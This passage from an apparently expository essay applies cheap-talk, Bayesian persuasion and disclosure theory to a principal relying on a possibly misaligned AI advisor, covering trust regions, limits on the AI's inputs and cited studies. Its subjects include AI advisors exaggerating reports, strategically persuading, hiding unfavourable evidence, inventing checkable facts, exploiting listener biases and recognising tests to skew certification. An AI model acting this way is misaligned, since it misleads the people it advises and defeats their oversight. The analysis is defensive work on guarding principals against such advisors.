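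By this measure the language models behaved like level-1 senders, since x + b is the best report to a listener who will believe it. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, note that human senders also tend to add something to the true number instead of naming a range. The difficulty of the game seems to matter too. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, again found overcommunication among Taiwanese participants, who nevertheless played closer to equilibrium with three states than with five.

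People don't always reach equilibrium with practice. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment in which receivers were still choosing one sender type's favourite action after 40 rounds, although no equilibrium allows this. They also describe a market experiment in which buyers believed sellers' exaggerated claims and often paid more than the asset was worth.

An advisor may be more truthful than the theory predicts because it expects the principal to believe it or because it has some aversion to lying, and the reason matters to the principal. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) found that the vast majority of strategic truth-telling by people was the best response to their beliefs about the other player, which suggests that aversion to lying plays a smaller part.

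For an AI, honesty training might work like a cost of lying. Suppose it adds k × (m − x)² to the AI's loss, where m is the report, and the principal subtracts d from every report. The AI then minimises

(m − d − x − b)² + k × (m − x)²

and it does so by exaggerating by (b + d)/(1 + k). This equals the d that she subtracts when d = b/k. So if k is 1, adding exactly b is an equilibrium, at least away from the top of the scale, and she recovers x. Blume and colleagues describe a similar model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who call the result "language inflation".

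The models' announcements of x + b therefore have two possible explanations. A principal could distinguish them by telling the AI that she will subtract 0.04. A level-1 sender with no cost of lying would switch to x + 0.08, while one with k = 1 would stay at x + 0.04.

### Algorithms that learn the game

The language models played without feedback, but a developer may keep training an AI on what users do after its advice. Two groups of economists have simulated simple versions of such an AI using Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes experiments with others.

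Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, let a learning sender play a learning receiver on a six-point scale. The two nearly always settled at or very near an equilibrium. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, it was the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Below 0.1, full honesty is an equilibrium because the scale is too coarse for a small exaggeration to benefit the sender, but the algorithms played it only when the bias was almost zero.

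In one variant, where low values of x were more likely than high ones, the receiver ended up worse off than if it had ignored the sender. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, paired the learning sender with a receiver who always knows its current strategy and responds optimally. They proved that the sender never settles on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria unless the bias is tiny compared with the gaps on the scale. In their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used one message for all values of x above some threshold and kept changing the messages it used for lower values. A sender with a low x learns to use the message for a slightly higher x, and the receiver adjusts. The lowest message falls out of use until senders in the middle of the scale start using it, and then the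 cycle repeats.

These messages keep changing meaning, but they are more informative than those in the best equilibrium, and both parties do better. This result depends on the receiver keeping up with every change. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that advice would be less informative if she adapted more slowly than the sender, and that the cycles might even collapse into babbling. A human principal who refits her error model once a year while the vendor retrains the AI every month is probably closer to that case.

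### Theory or observation

The principal can now take a report at face value, subtract the bias, or read the report as a cell of the four-cell equilibrium. With a bias of 0.04, her typical errors in percentage points would be as follows, compared with 29 if she ignored the AI:

| What the AI does | Takes the report at face value | Subtracts 0.04 | Reads it as a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces x + 0.04 | 4 | under 1 | 13 |
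| Announces x + 0.08 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| Names a random number from its cell | 16 | 17 | 11 |

The equilibrium reading needs no data on how the advisor reports and, unlike a correction for past behaviour, doesn't give the advisor a reason to change. But it requires the principal to know the AI's bias and to share with the AI an understanding of the whole game, including her prior beliefs. Equilibrium has also predicted behaviour badly. People and language models revealed more than it predicts, and the learning algorithms settled into it in one setting but not in the other. If the AI just adds its bias to what it knows, a principal who uses the equilibrium reading discards most of the information in a nearly perfect report.

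Observed behaviour is therefore the better starting point when the AI's strategy was fixed before anyone could learn how she reads its reports, as with a model that its developer has finished training. She should estimate the exaggeration from recent cases with the same stakes instead of assuming it equals b. If the developer keeps training the AI on decisions like hers, an old estimate is likely to be too small, because each correction she makes rewards a larger exaggeration.

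She can also put both possibilities into one likelihood. Suppose she thinks the AI adds 0.04 with probability 0.8 and names a random number from its cell with probability 0.2, and it reports 0.62. That report is equally likely under either strategy, so the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2. The first strategy implies that x is 0.58, and the second gives a best estimate of 0.755. She should choose 0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.755 = 0.615, which is very close to the AI's report, but she should be much less certain of it than the report's two decimal places suggest.

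## What changes when the advisor can commit or its evidence can be checked

If the AI can fix its reporting strategy before it sees the facts, cheap talk becomes Bayesian persuasion, which helps the AI much more than the principal. If the AI can withhold evidence but not forge it, the principal may learn everything the AI knows.

### An advisor that commits to its strategy

Suppose an AI reviews projects for a principal who approves any project she thinks is at least 50% likely to be good. Only 30% of projects are good, so without advice she rejects them all. The AI learns whether each project is good, and it gains from every approval. In cheap talk, it would always say "approve", so she would ignore it.

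Now let the AI commit to a reporting strategy before it sees any project, and let the principal know that strategy exactly. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same numbers for a prosecutor who wants convictions from a judge. The AI does best by recommending every good project and a random 3/7 of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 projects, it recommends the 300 good ones and 300 of the 700 bad ones. A recommended project is then good with probability 0.5, just enough for her to approve it. She approves 60% of projects, although she knows that only 30% are good and that the AI designed its strategy to win approvals. (If she rejected projects when exactly undecided, the AI would recommend slightly fewer bad ones.)

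The AI doesn't mislead her on average. She believes 0.5 after "approve", and half of those projects are good. She believes 0 after "reject", and none of those are. Weighted by how often they occur, her beliefs average to the prior:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility. They proved that the AI can produce any set of beliefs that averages to the prior by choosing a suitable reporting strategy, so Bayes' rule places no other limit on the AI.

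Yet the principal gains nothing from the AI's advice, because she is right about 700 projects with or without it. Without the advice she rejects everything, and with it she is right about the 400 she rejects and half of the 600 she approves. An honest AI would have made her right about all 1,000. Calibration doesn't protect her either, because an AI that stated a probability of 0.5 for the 600 approved projects and 0 for the others would be perfectly calibrated.

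A graph of the AI's payoff against the principal's belief gives the best strategy in general. Here the payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there upwards. A strategy that produces two beliefs has an average payoff on the straight line between their two points, directly above the prior. The highest value that any strategy can reach is the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never goes below the graph. In this example it rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at 0.3 is 0.6, the AI's approval rate, and the ends of the line are the beliefs that the AI should produce. Bayes' rule then gives the strategy itself:

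P("approve" given bad) = P(bad given "approve") × P("approve") / P(bad) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7

The AI would do best to reveal everything if its payoff curved upwards throughout as a function of her belief, as the square of her belief does, and to reveal nothing if the payoff curved downwards throughout.

The principal could do better by making a commitment of her own. If a rule bound her to approve only projects that are at least 90% likely to be good, the AI would recommend the 300 good ones and 33 bad ones, and she would decide correctly on 967 projects. The rule has to be hard to waive, because a report that made her 60% sure that a project was good would tempt her to approve it.

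### Whether a deployed model is committed

*Information Bargaining* (2025) divides the sender's commitment into three parts: the sender chooses a strategy before the case arises, honestly tells the receiver what the strategy is, and then follows it. A deployed model has something like the first and third, because training has already fixed its weights and, until somebody changes them, the same input leads to the same probabilities of each report. The second is missing, since even the developer can't write the strategy down.

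Researchers disagree about which theory fits a language model's advice. Hasani Balyani and colleagues prefer cheap talk because the model gives its advice after seeing the case and can't commit to a policy that outsiders have verified. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues for Bayesian persuasion, on the grounds that training on human ratings shapes a model's text into a policy chosen for its effect on what users believe.

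Fixed weights keep the strategy from changing, but training determines which strategy the model learns. Suppose training rewards every approval while the principal's way of reading reports stays the same. Recommending one more bad project always earns more reward, so the model learns to recommend them all. It would learn to recommend only 3/7 of the bad projects if training continued long enough for principals to notice bad recommendations and approve less often. Persuasion theory therefore fits best when a developer chooses the model's overall behaviour with its reputation in mind.

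The principal can also try to learn the model's strategy by testing it on projects whose quality she knows. If it recommends 3/7 of bad projects, then in a test of 100 bad ones it will usually recommend between 33 and 53. Her estimate of how likely a recommended project is to be good could therefore be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.56, even if she knows that the model recommends every good one. Her approval threshold is in the middle of that range, because the model's best strategy makes the true probability equal to the threshold.

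*Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows that strategies designed for a fully informed receiver perform worse when the receiver has to infer the strategy from repeated rounds. An AI that expected her to make errors in inferring its strategy would have reason to aim for a belief above the minimum she needs to follow a recommendation. If it aimed for a belief of 0.6, it would recommend only 200 of the 700 bad projects. She would then be right about 800 projects instead of 700, so her uncertainty about the strategy can help her.

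Testing is useful only if the AI behaves the same way afterwards. Zhang and Li (2026) make this assumption explicit in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*. In their model, a fixed policy determines some recommendations and the sender chooses the others, and the receiver can't tell which is which. Before she acts, a trusted certifier gives her a sample of recommendations with the true outcomes.

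She can learn from the sample how often each recommendation goes with each outcome, but not always why. Suppose the policy binds with probability 4/7. The AI would recommend 3/7 of bad projects if the policy was honest and the sender recommended everything when free to choose. It would also recommend 3/7 if the policy recommended three quarters of bad projects and the sender was honest when free to choose. She should act on a recommendation the same way in either case, so she doesn't need to know which is true. But the certifier has to guarantee that the sender can't influence the sample and that the arrangement stays the same in use. A model that recognises tests would break the first condition, and an unannounced update could break the second.

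### Commitment that holds only some of the time

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who announces an official strategy but is bound by it only with probability χ. Otherwise, the sender sees the facts and then sends whatever report it likes. An AI might be in this position if its developer published a reporting policy but training instilled it imperfectly.

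In the project example, an AI that isn't bound by its official strategy always says "approve". So even if the official strategy is completely honest, the AI recommends a bad project with probability 1 − χ. The principal follows recommendations only if that probability is at most 3/7, so χ must be at least 4/7. Above 4/7, the AI can make up for the times it isn't bound by making its official strategy more honest, and still get 60% of projects approved. Just below 4/7, even a completely honest official strategy isn't enough, and approvals drop from 60% to zero.

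The principal is right on 70% of projects at every value of χ, but in other cases she does better when the AI's commitment is weaker. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a government wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can invest 0, 1 or 2 units, and it invests 2 only if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good.

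With full commitment, the government chooses a report that is right three times in four. The firm then invests 1.5 units on average and expects a profit of 1/4, the same as it would make without the report. When χ is 2/3, such a report no longer persuades the firm to invest 2, so the government commissions a fully accurate one. The firm's expected profit rises to 1/3, while its average investment falls to 4/3. If χ is any lower, the government can do no better than say nothing, and the firm invests 1.

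Lipnowski and colleagues also describe results from Min (2021), *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment*. A sender is never worse off when it is more likely to be bound by its commitment. In Crawford and Sobel's game, some chance of commitment makes both the sender and the receiver better off.

Repeated dealings might provide part of this commitment. *Dynamic cheap talk without feedback* considers a sender who can be caught deviating only if some message appears more or less often than it should. A principal who never learned how her projects turned out could still limit the AI to recommending 30% of them. An AI that cares only about the number of approvals would then gain nothing by recommending a bad project in place of a good one, though it would have no reason to be honest either. The limit would also have to match the true share of good projects.

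### A ceiling on what a committed advisor adds

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study how much a principal can gain from a committed AI when she faces many questions at once. The state is a string of n bits, which could represent n projects that are each good (1) or bad (0). The AI sees the whole string, and the principal knows the AI's strategy. She guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess, while the AI scores a point each time she guesses 1.

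Let R₀ be the score she expects from her prior alone, and R her expected score under the AI's best strategy (the best one for her, if several are tied). Yachbes and Tardos prove that

R ≤ (n + R₀) / 2

The AI therefore closes at most half of the gap between her prior score and a perfect one. Since guessing the more likely value of each bit gets at least half of them right on average, R can't exceed 1.5 times R₀.

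The proof has two steps:

1. If a project is bad, either the principal scores by guessing 0 or the AI scores because she guesses 1. If it is good, both score when she guesses 1. Their combined score is therefore at most n plus the number of good projects.
2. The AI can always draw a decoy string from the prior and show it to her with the real one, without saying which is which. Each is equally likely to be real, so she can guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. For a bit with a prior probability p of being 1, this gives the AI 2p − p² points on average.

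When p is at most 1/2, 2p − p² is at least 3p/2. The principal therefore scores at most 1 + p − 3p/2 = 1 − p/2, which is halfway between her prior score of 1 − p and the score of 1 she would get with certainty. When p is above 1/2, the same reasoning gives the halfway point. The AI's best strategy earns it at least as much in total as the decoy does, so the limit holds for the sum over all the bits.

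If the bits are independent, she gains nothing, because the AI can treat each project as it treated the single one above. If they are correlated, what the AI reveals about one project may also reveal something about another. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example in which her expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The formula would have allowed 4.55. The highest possible ratio is therefore between 1.26 and 1.5, but its exact value is unknown.

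The 3/2 is an upper bound, so the principal may not improve at all. She is guaranteed only to do no worse than she would with her prior alone, since she knows the advisor's strategy and could ignore its reports. The bound applies only when a single advisor sees the whole state and the principal values every correct guess equally, so it doesn't cover cases where one wrong approval could ruin her.

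### Evidence that the advisor can withhold but not forge

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model in which the sender can hide evidence but can't fake it. Suppose the AI has an authentic test score for a project, equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and wants the principal's estimate of it to be as high as possible. It can show her the score or say nothing.

1. If the AI never showed a score, she would estimate 3, the average. An AI with a 4 or 5 would do better to show it.
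2. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, so she would estimate 2. An AI with a 3 would show it.
3. Silence would now mean 1 or 2, an estimate of 1.5. An AI with a 2 would show it.
4. Only a 1 is left, so she would take silence to mean 1.

Economists call this unravelling. She learns the score every time, even though the AI has the same one-sided motive that makes cheap talk uninformative. The argument works only if she knows that the AI has a score, that it loses nothing by showing it, and which direction it wants to push her.

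Commitment has opposite effects depending on whether the principal can check the evidence, as the project example shows:

| | AI can't commit | AI commits to a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Principal can't check reports | 0% approved, 70% of decisions right | 60% approved, 70% right |
| AI can hide evidence but not forge it | 30% approved, 100% right | 60% approved, 70% right |

When the decision-maker can't check the AI's reports, commitment makes them informative, though the AI gets all the benefit. If she can check the evidence, the AI can use commitment to prevent the unravelling that would otherwise lead it to disclose everything. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) tested this contrast with human participants. Their responses to commitment broadly followed the theory, though not everyone behaved as predicted.

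The principal should choose the test herself, because checkable evidence doesn't help her much if the AI chooses it. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a sender who picks an investigation, sees the result privately and may conceal it, but can't misstate it. If the receiver knows which investigation the sender picked, the possible outcomes are the same as under full commitment. An AI could pick a test that all good projects and 3/7 of bad ones pass, and then show the principal every result. She would approve 60% of projects and gain nothing, even though every result was genuine.

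### When the principal doesn't know what evidence exists

Unravelling stops early if the AI might have no evidence and can't prove that it has none. Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985. Suppose there is some chance that nobody ran the test. An AI with a low score can then keep quiet and pass for one that has no score:

| Chance that the AI has no score | Scores it hides | Her estimate after silence |
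|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 at most | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 2.57 |

In the last row, the AI has no score with probability 0.5, and it hides a 1 or 2 with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Her estimate after silence is therefore (0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5)/0.7 = 2.57. An AI with a 2 prefers this estimate to showing its score, while one with a 3 does not. If she could check whether the test had taken place, for instance in a log that the AI can't edit, the unravelling would resume.

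She may also be unsure how many pieces of evidence the AI has. *Verifiability and effective persuasion* (Cabau and Li, 2022) describes a model by Wioletta Dziuda in which the expert can prove each argument he makes but can't prove that he has made them all. In this model, full disclosure never happens in equilibrium. The sycophantic chatbot that reported only true facts exploited a similar problem, since its user couldn't see what it had left out.

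Sometimes an advisor can prove that it found something but not that it found nothing. In an example from Dye, an accountant who finds an error can show it to the board, but one who finds no error can't prove that. An AI that examines software can likewise point to a fault but can't prove that it found none. If its vendor profits from installations, the AI has an incentive to hide faults, which are the only findings it can prove.

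Cabau and Li study panels of experts who share a bias. The experts can reveal everything in equilibrium if they can prove the findings that favour their side. If they can prove only findings against it, and their preferences differ enough from the decision-maker's, they can't influence her. A principal who suspects that an AI favours installation should therefore ask for proof of safety, such as a record of passed tests that she specified, and treat a missing record as evidence that installation is unsafe. If she instead asks the AI to list any faults it found, she can't tell whether an empty list means it found none or withheld them.

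Disclosure may also cost the sender something, for example by revealing a trade secret. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) give the sender a private cost of disclosure and treat having no evidence as an infinite cost. A modest fixed cost doesn't always stop unravelling, because if very bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so bad that disclosing is worth the cost. They also found that companies' earnings forecasts include a lot of bad news, which the standard models rule out but uncertain costs can explain. A principal who treats silence as proof of the worst will therefore sometimes be too harsh.

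A published test doesn't rule out strategic reporting if the AI or its vendor can run others in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender with one public experiment and an unknown number of secret ones, whose results it may show or hide. If the receiver is unsure enough about that number, and the sender would gain from hiding results after its ideal public experiment, the sender can't do as well as under full commitment. The freedom to select results can hurt the sender because the receiver discounts the results it shows.

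### Language models as persuaders

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tests persuasion using datasets of human debates. One model argued for a claim, and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rated its agreement with the claim on a 1-to-7 scale before and after. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the seven persuaders tested, raised the rating by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 over three rounds. Training a much smaller persuader with reinforcement learning increased its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38.

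A gain of 1.27 points is more than the theory allows. A Bayesian listener's beliefs average to her prior, so the persuader can raise her average rating only by exploiting the jumps between one rating and the next. If the ratings correspond to evenly spaced beliefs, this adds less than one point on average. Gains above one point suggest that the listener wasn't updating correctly, unless its starting beliefs were systematically too low. The choice of listener also mattered more than the choice of persuader. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points. These experiments therefore measure the listener's gullibility at least as much as the persuader's strategy.

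Persuaders can learn to exploit biases in how listeners update their beliefs. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned trial records from London's Old Bailey into games between a prosecutor and a court. Large models playing the court roughly followed Bayes' rule, with beliefs that correlated moderately with the calculated ones, while small models did worse. The researchers also trained small models to persuade simulated listeners with various biases, such as giving the prior too much weight. These persuaders changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than ones trained only against Bayesian listeners, and the advantage held even against GPT-5-mini.

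In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the persuader replaced commitment with a statement about its own honesty. For example, a car seller might say that if the car is bad, the buyer should assume an 80% chance that the seller is lying. The persuader chose these odds to make acceptance as likely as possible, and in one version it also showed the Bayesian calculation. With that version, DeepSeek-V3.1 persuaded its listeners 98% of the time, compared with 58% for a simple appeal. Listeners whose prompts explained Bayesian persuasion accepted the simple appeal 42% of the time, compared with 73% for other listeners, but they accepted 99% of the offers that came with odds.

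Nothing bound the persuader to those odds. An AI that recommends every project could tell the principal that it recommends only 3/7 of the bad ones, and if she believed it, she would approve every project. The stated odds are cheap talk about the error model, so she should never take the alignment probability from the advisor, only from her own tests or outside evidence.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies a setting closer to the conditions in which a principal might use an AI's advice. In its game, MixTalk, the sender describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, making some claims that the receiver can check and some that it can't. Each check lowers the receiver's payoff, and the sender incurs a penalty if a perfectly reliable check exposes a false claim. The five models tested shifted between inventing checkable facts, exaggerating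 uncheckable ones and leaving things out, depending on what the receiver could verify.

Models that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers. In one example, an AI screening insurance claims detected that the sender had left out the patient's risk factors and lowered its estimate of those factors. It then wrongly interpreted the omission as a sign of severe symptoms, and its overall assessment was too favourable. Receivers made better decisions when their prompts included a summary of successful play from earlier games.

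## Updating when the advisor's strategy is unknown

The principal often cannot check the AI's evidence or learn its reporting policy, but she may have some idea of how likely the AI is to be honest. If she puts the alignment probability α at 0.9, she must also specify what the AI does in the other 10% of cases to use the mixture likelihood. It might favour its vendor, sabotage her, or pursue an unidentified goal left over from training.

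Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, work out what she should do. In their model, the advisor reports its true belief with probability α and is otherwise misaligned, which means that it may send any report at all. The principal knows α and how often an honest advisor would hold each belief. She chooses the rule for responding to reports that maximises

α × (expected payoff if the advisor is honest) + (1 − α) × (lowest possible expected payoff if it is misaligned)

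The second term covers every strategy a misaligned advisor could use against her rule. She uses the worst case because she can't rule out any report, and she doesn't have to think the AI is out to harm her to do so.

### The trust region

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to choosing a trust region, the set of reported beliefs that the principal takes at face value. If a report is inside the region, she combines it with her own information as though she were sure the AI was honest. If it is outside, she replaces it with a belief on the region's edge and proceeds as if the AI had reported that belief.

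With two states, the region is an interval containing the prior, and she moves any report outside it to the nearer end. With more states, she picks the trusted belief whose best decision would lose her the least if the report were true. A wider region lets her use more of what an honest AI knows, but it also lets a misaligned AI mislead her with more extreme reports.

For a worked case, suppose the principal must state a probability that an update is safe, and her loss is the squared error, as in the Brier score. Her prior is 1/2, and an honest AI is equally likely to hold any belief from 0 to 1. The most harmful AI then claims near-certain safety when it thinks the update is probably unsafe, and near-certain danger when it thinks the opposite. The upper limit t has to equal the proportion of safe updates among all those with reports above t:

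t × [α(1 − t) + (1 − α)/2] = α(1 − t²)/2 + (1 − α)/8

The bracket is the share of updates that get such a report, and the right-hand side is the share that get one and are safe. In each, the first term comes from the honest AI and the second from the misaligned one. Solving for t gives

t = [1 + α − √((1 − α)(1 + 2α))] / (2α)

and the lower limit is 1 − t. Dworczak and Smolin derive the same limits for a medical example, but the figures here and in the rest of the worked case are not from their paper:

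| α | Range taken at face value | She treats a report of 0.70 as | She treats a report of 0.99 as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Even if the AI is 90% likely to be aligned, she treats a report of 0.99 as 0.76, because only about 76% of the updates that get high reports are safe. Out of 1,000 updates, the AI is honest about 900, and for about 215 of these it puts the probability of safety above 0.76, at 0.88 on average. It is misaligned for the other 100, and for 50 of those it thinks the update is probably unsafe, with an average probability of safety of 0.25, but reports a high number. That makes 265 high reports, and about 202 of those updates are safe.

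At α = 0.9, the rule costs her little if the AI is honest and saves her a lot if it is not:

| Her rule | Squared error, honest AI | Squared error, most harmful AI | Average at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Take every report at face value | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.225 |
| Trust only 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.176 | 0.449 | 0.203 |

The limits depend heavily on what an honest AI would usually report. If an honest AI nearly always knew the answer and reported either 0.99 or 0.01, a report of 0.99 would be much less suspicious, and she could treat it as a probability of 0.89. She therefore needs a record of the probabilities the AI reports in a setting where she trusts it and it is calibrated.

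### Combining a limited report with other evidence

In Dworczak and Smolin's medical example, a doctor has examined a patient and also has an AI's reading of a scan. She orders further tests if illness is more likely than not. Suppose α is 0.9 and the AI reports a 0.99 probability of illness, while her own examination gives odds of 4 to 1 that the patient is healthy. She replaces 0.99 with 0.76, which is odds of about 3.2 to 1. The combined odds of illness are then 3.2/4 = 0.8, a probability of 0.44, so she orders no tests. If she had taken the report at face value, her combined odds would have been about 25 to 1 in favour of illness.

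Under this rule, the AI's report alone can never settle the question. If the doctor's own evidence puts the probability of illness below 0.24, she won't order tests whatever the AI reports. She doesn't discount her own evidence, because limiting the influence of the AI's report is the only protection she needs.

The trust region also shifts towards beliefs where her decision is less sensitive to new information. If testing a sick patient matters more than sparing a healthy one the test, she should be more willing to accept high reports and more sceptical of low ones. In this example, though, making the sick patient four times as important moves the range at α = 0.9 only from 0.238–0.762 to 0.245–0.770.

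### A Bayesian facing one particular adversary

The rule can still be consistent with supra-Bayesian updating even though the principal never writes down a strategy for the misaligned AI. Dworczak and Smolin show that, when there are finitely many possible signals, some optimal rule is also a Bayesian's best response to a strategy that does the most harm against that rule, so the rule and the strategy are in equilibrium.

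In the worked case, a misaligned AI that thinks the update is probably unsafe does equally well with any report above 0.76, since she treats them all alike. It can therefore spread its false reports so that Bayes' rule gives exactly 0.76 after each one. It has to send the most extreme reports most often, because those would otherwise be the most convincing. With α at 0.9, it could do this in such a way that a report of 0.80 came from a misaligned AI 7% of the time and a report of 0.99 came from one 31% of the time. After the second report, she would calculate

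0.69 × 0.99 + 0.31 × 0.25 = 0.76

A misaligned AI never sends a report between 0.24 and 0.76, so she can take those at face value.

The principal can therefore keep the mixture likelihood and use this strategy for the misaligned type. She doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance, because following it after each report is her best response to the adversary she has assumed.

The same pattern can arise without an adversary who wants to hurt her. Dworczak and Smolin cite a 2025 model by Alonso and Padró i Miquel in which two opposed parties manipulate the news to push the public's beliefs in opposite directions. Citizens also take moderate messages at face value and limit the influence of extreme ones. But in Crawford and Sobel's game, the receiver learns only a range from even a moderate report.

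### How much alignment is enough

With two states, advice from an AI that is honest with probability α ≤ 1/2 has no value to a principal who plans for the worst case, because a misaligned AI can make the reports uninformative. At α = 0.2, for example, the misaligned AI can invert its signal a quarter of the time, which cancels out the honest reports, and say "safe" or "unsafe" at random the rest of the time. Each report is then equally likely in both states. If the principal knew that the misaligned AI always inverted its signal, she could benefit from the advice by believing the opposite of each report.

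A misaligned AI has more difficulty making its reports worthless when there are more states. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any one of four software modules, and the principal has time to inspect only one. An honest AI names the faulty module. If α is 0.4 and she inspects whichever module the AI names, she finds the fault at least 40% of the time, compared with 25% if she guesses. A misaligned AI can always name a wrong module, but it has three to choose from, so it can't name any one of them as often as the honest AI names the right one. It could make the reports worthless only if α were 1/4 or less.

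With N states, the threshold is between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the advisor knows. Even with many states, it stays at 1/2 if the advisor's beliefs are spread evenly in every direction around the prior, because a misaligned advisor can then always report the exact opposite of what it believes.

The threshold can also be higher than 1/2 if the principal has only two possible actions and no information of her own. The trust region then doesn't grow gradually with α. She should trust either every report or none, except at the threshold itself, where both are optimal. The threshold depends on two quantities:

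- G is her expected gain from acting in the cases where an honest advisor would favour acting.
- L is her expected loss from acting in the cases where it would not.

She should trust the advisor if α is greater than the larger of G and L divided by their sum.

In the example of the AI that examines updates, its accuracy is 90%, the prior is even, and the principal installs if she is at least 80% sure the update is safe. This cutoff is right if a safe installation is worth 1 to her and an unsafe one is worth −4. Installing is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average after a good signal and 0.1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 after a bad one. Each signal comes up half the time, so G is 0.25 and L is 1.75. The threshold is 1.75/2 = 0.875.

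When she knew that the dishonest type always said "safe", she needed α to be at least 0.86. Not knowing its strategy therefore barely affects this decision, because her main risk is a false "safe", which both calculations allow for.

### Limiting what the AI is told

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study the earlier choice of how much information to give an AI that may be misaligned. In their example, a treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the rest. The principal gains 1 for each patient she treats correctly and loses 1 for each she treats wrongly. She gives the AI an attribute that 40% of patients have and 60% lack, without knowing whether it is related to the treatment's effect. The AI reports how the two are related, and she treats any group in which the AI says at least half would benefit.

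At best, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who would benefit, and the AI says so. Her payoff per patient in the population is 0.4. At worst, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI reports that nobody with it would benefit and two thirds of those without it would. This report agrees with the one fact she can check, that 40% of all patients would benefit, since two thirds of 60% is 40%. She treats the 60% without the attribute, none of whom benefit, and her payoff is −0.6.

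She can limit the damage by giving the AI a rarer attribute. If slightly fewer than 20% of patients have it, the AI can't plausibly claim that half of the others would benefit, because that would be more than 40% of all patients. It can only influence the treatment of the smaller group:

| What the AI sees | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute that just under 20% have | 0.2 | −0.2 |
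| An attribute that 40% have | 0.4 | −0.6 |

These three points are the corners of what Fudenberg and Liang call the efficient frontier, where she can't improve one case without making the other worse. Moving from the first row to the second lowers the worst case by one unit for each unit it adds to the best case. Moving from the second to the third lowers it by two. If she weights the best case by the probability that the AI is aligned, she should share the common attribute when that probability is above 2/3, the rare one when it is between 1/2 and 2/3, and nothing when it is below 1/2.

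In a revised version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) give the principal more direct control by letting her fix the share of patients in each group who receive treatment, while the AI chooses which ones. Setting this share at 40% in the example improves the worst case from −0.6 to −0.4. Once she can do this, choosing how common an attribute is gives her no further advantage. Rare attributes were useful in the 2025 model because they capped the number of patients the AI could affect.

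A cap alone doesn't improve the terms of the trade, since each unit of gain in the best case still costs one in the worst. The revised model therefore adds a limit on how informative the AI's inputs can be. Suppose the treatment helps 4/9 of patients, and the principal puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. If the AI's inputs are unrestricted, she does best to ignore it. Now suppose she can find inputs that might identify patients who are sure to benefit, but can't identify any group in which fewer than a third would. She lets the AI choose 1/6 of patients for treatment. At best they all benefit and her payoff is 1/6. At worst a third of them do and she loses only 1/18. The weighted payoff is

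3/8 × 1/6 − 5/8 × 1/18 = 1/36

So she gains from an AI she thinks is more likely misaligned than aligned. When a treatment usually helps, the best restriction is the reverse, allowing only inputs that can reveal clear harm but not clear benefit.

Under the revised model, the principal should also rely on the AI first where the treatment's success rate is closest to 1/2. Suppose the treatment helps 4/9 of the youngest patients, 7/10 of the middle-aged and 1/10 of the oldest. As she grows more cautious, she should stop relying on the AI for the oldest group first, then the middle-aged, and finally the youngest. When the success rate is close to 1/2, she can restrict the inputs so that even the AI's worst choices are not much worse than an even bet.

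This assumes that she knows how informative an input could be without knowing what it indicates, which seems a strong assumption. Withholding inputs also does less to restrain a language model that learned much of what it needs in training. A cap on the number of decisions it can influence is easier to enforce.

Dworczak and Smolin's principal should always keep her own evidence from the AI, because a misaligned AI could use it against her.

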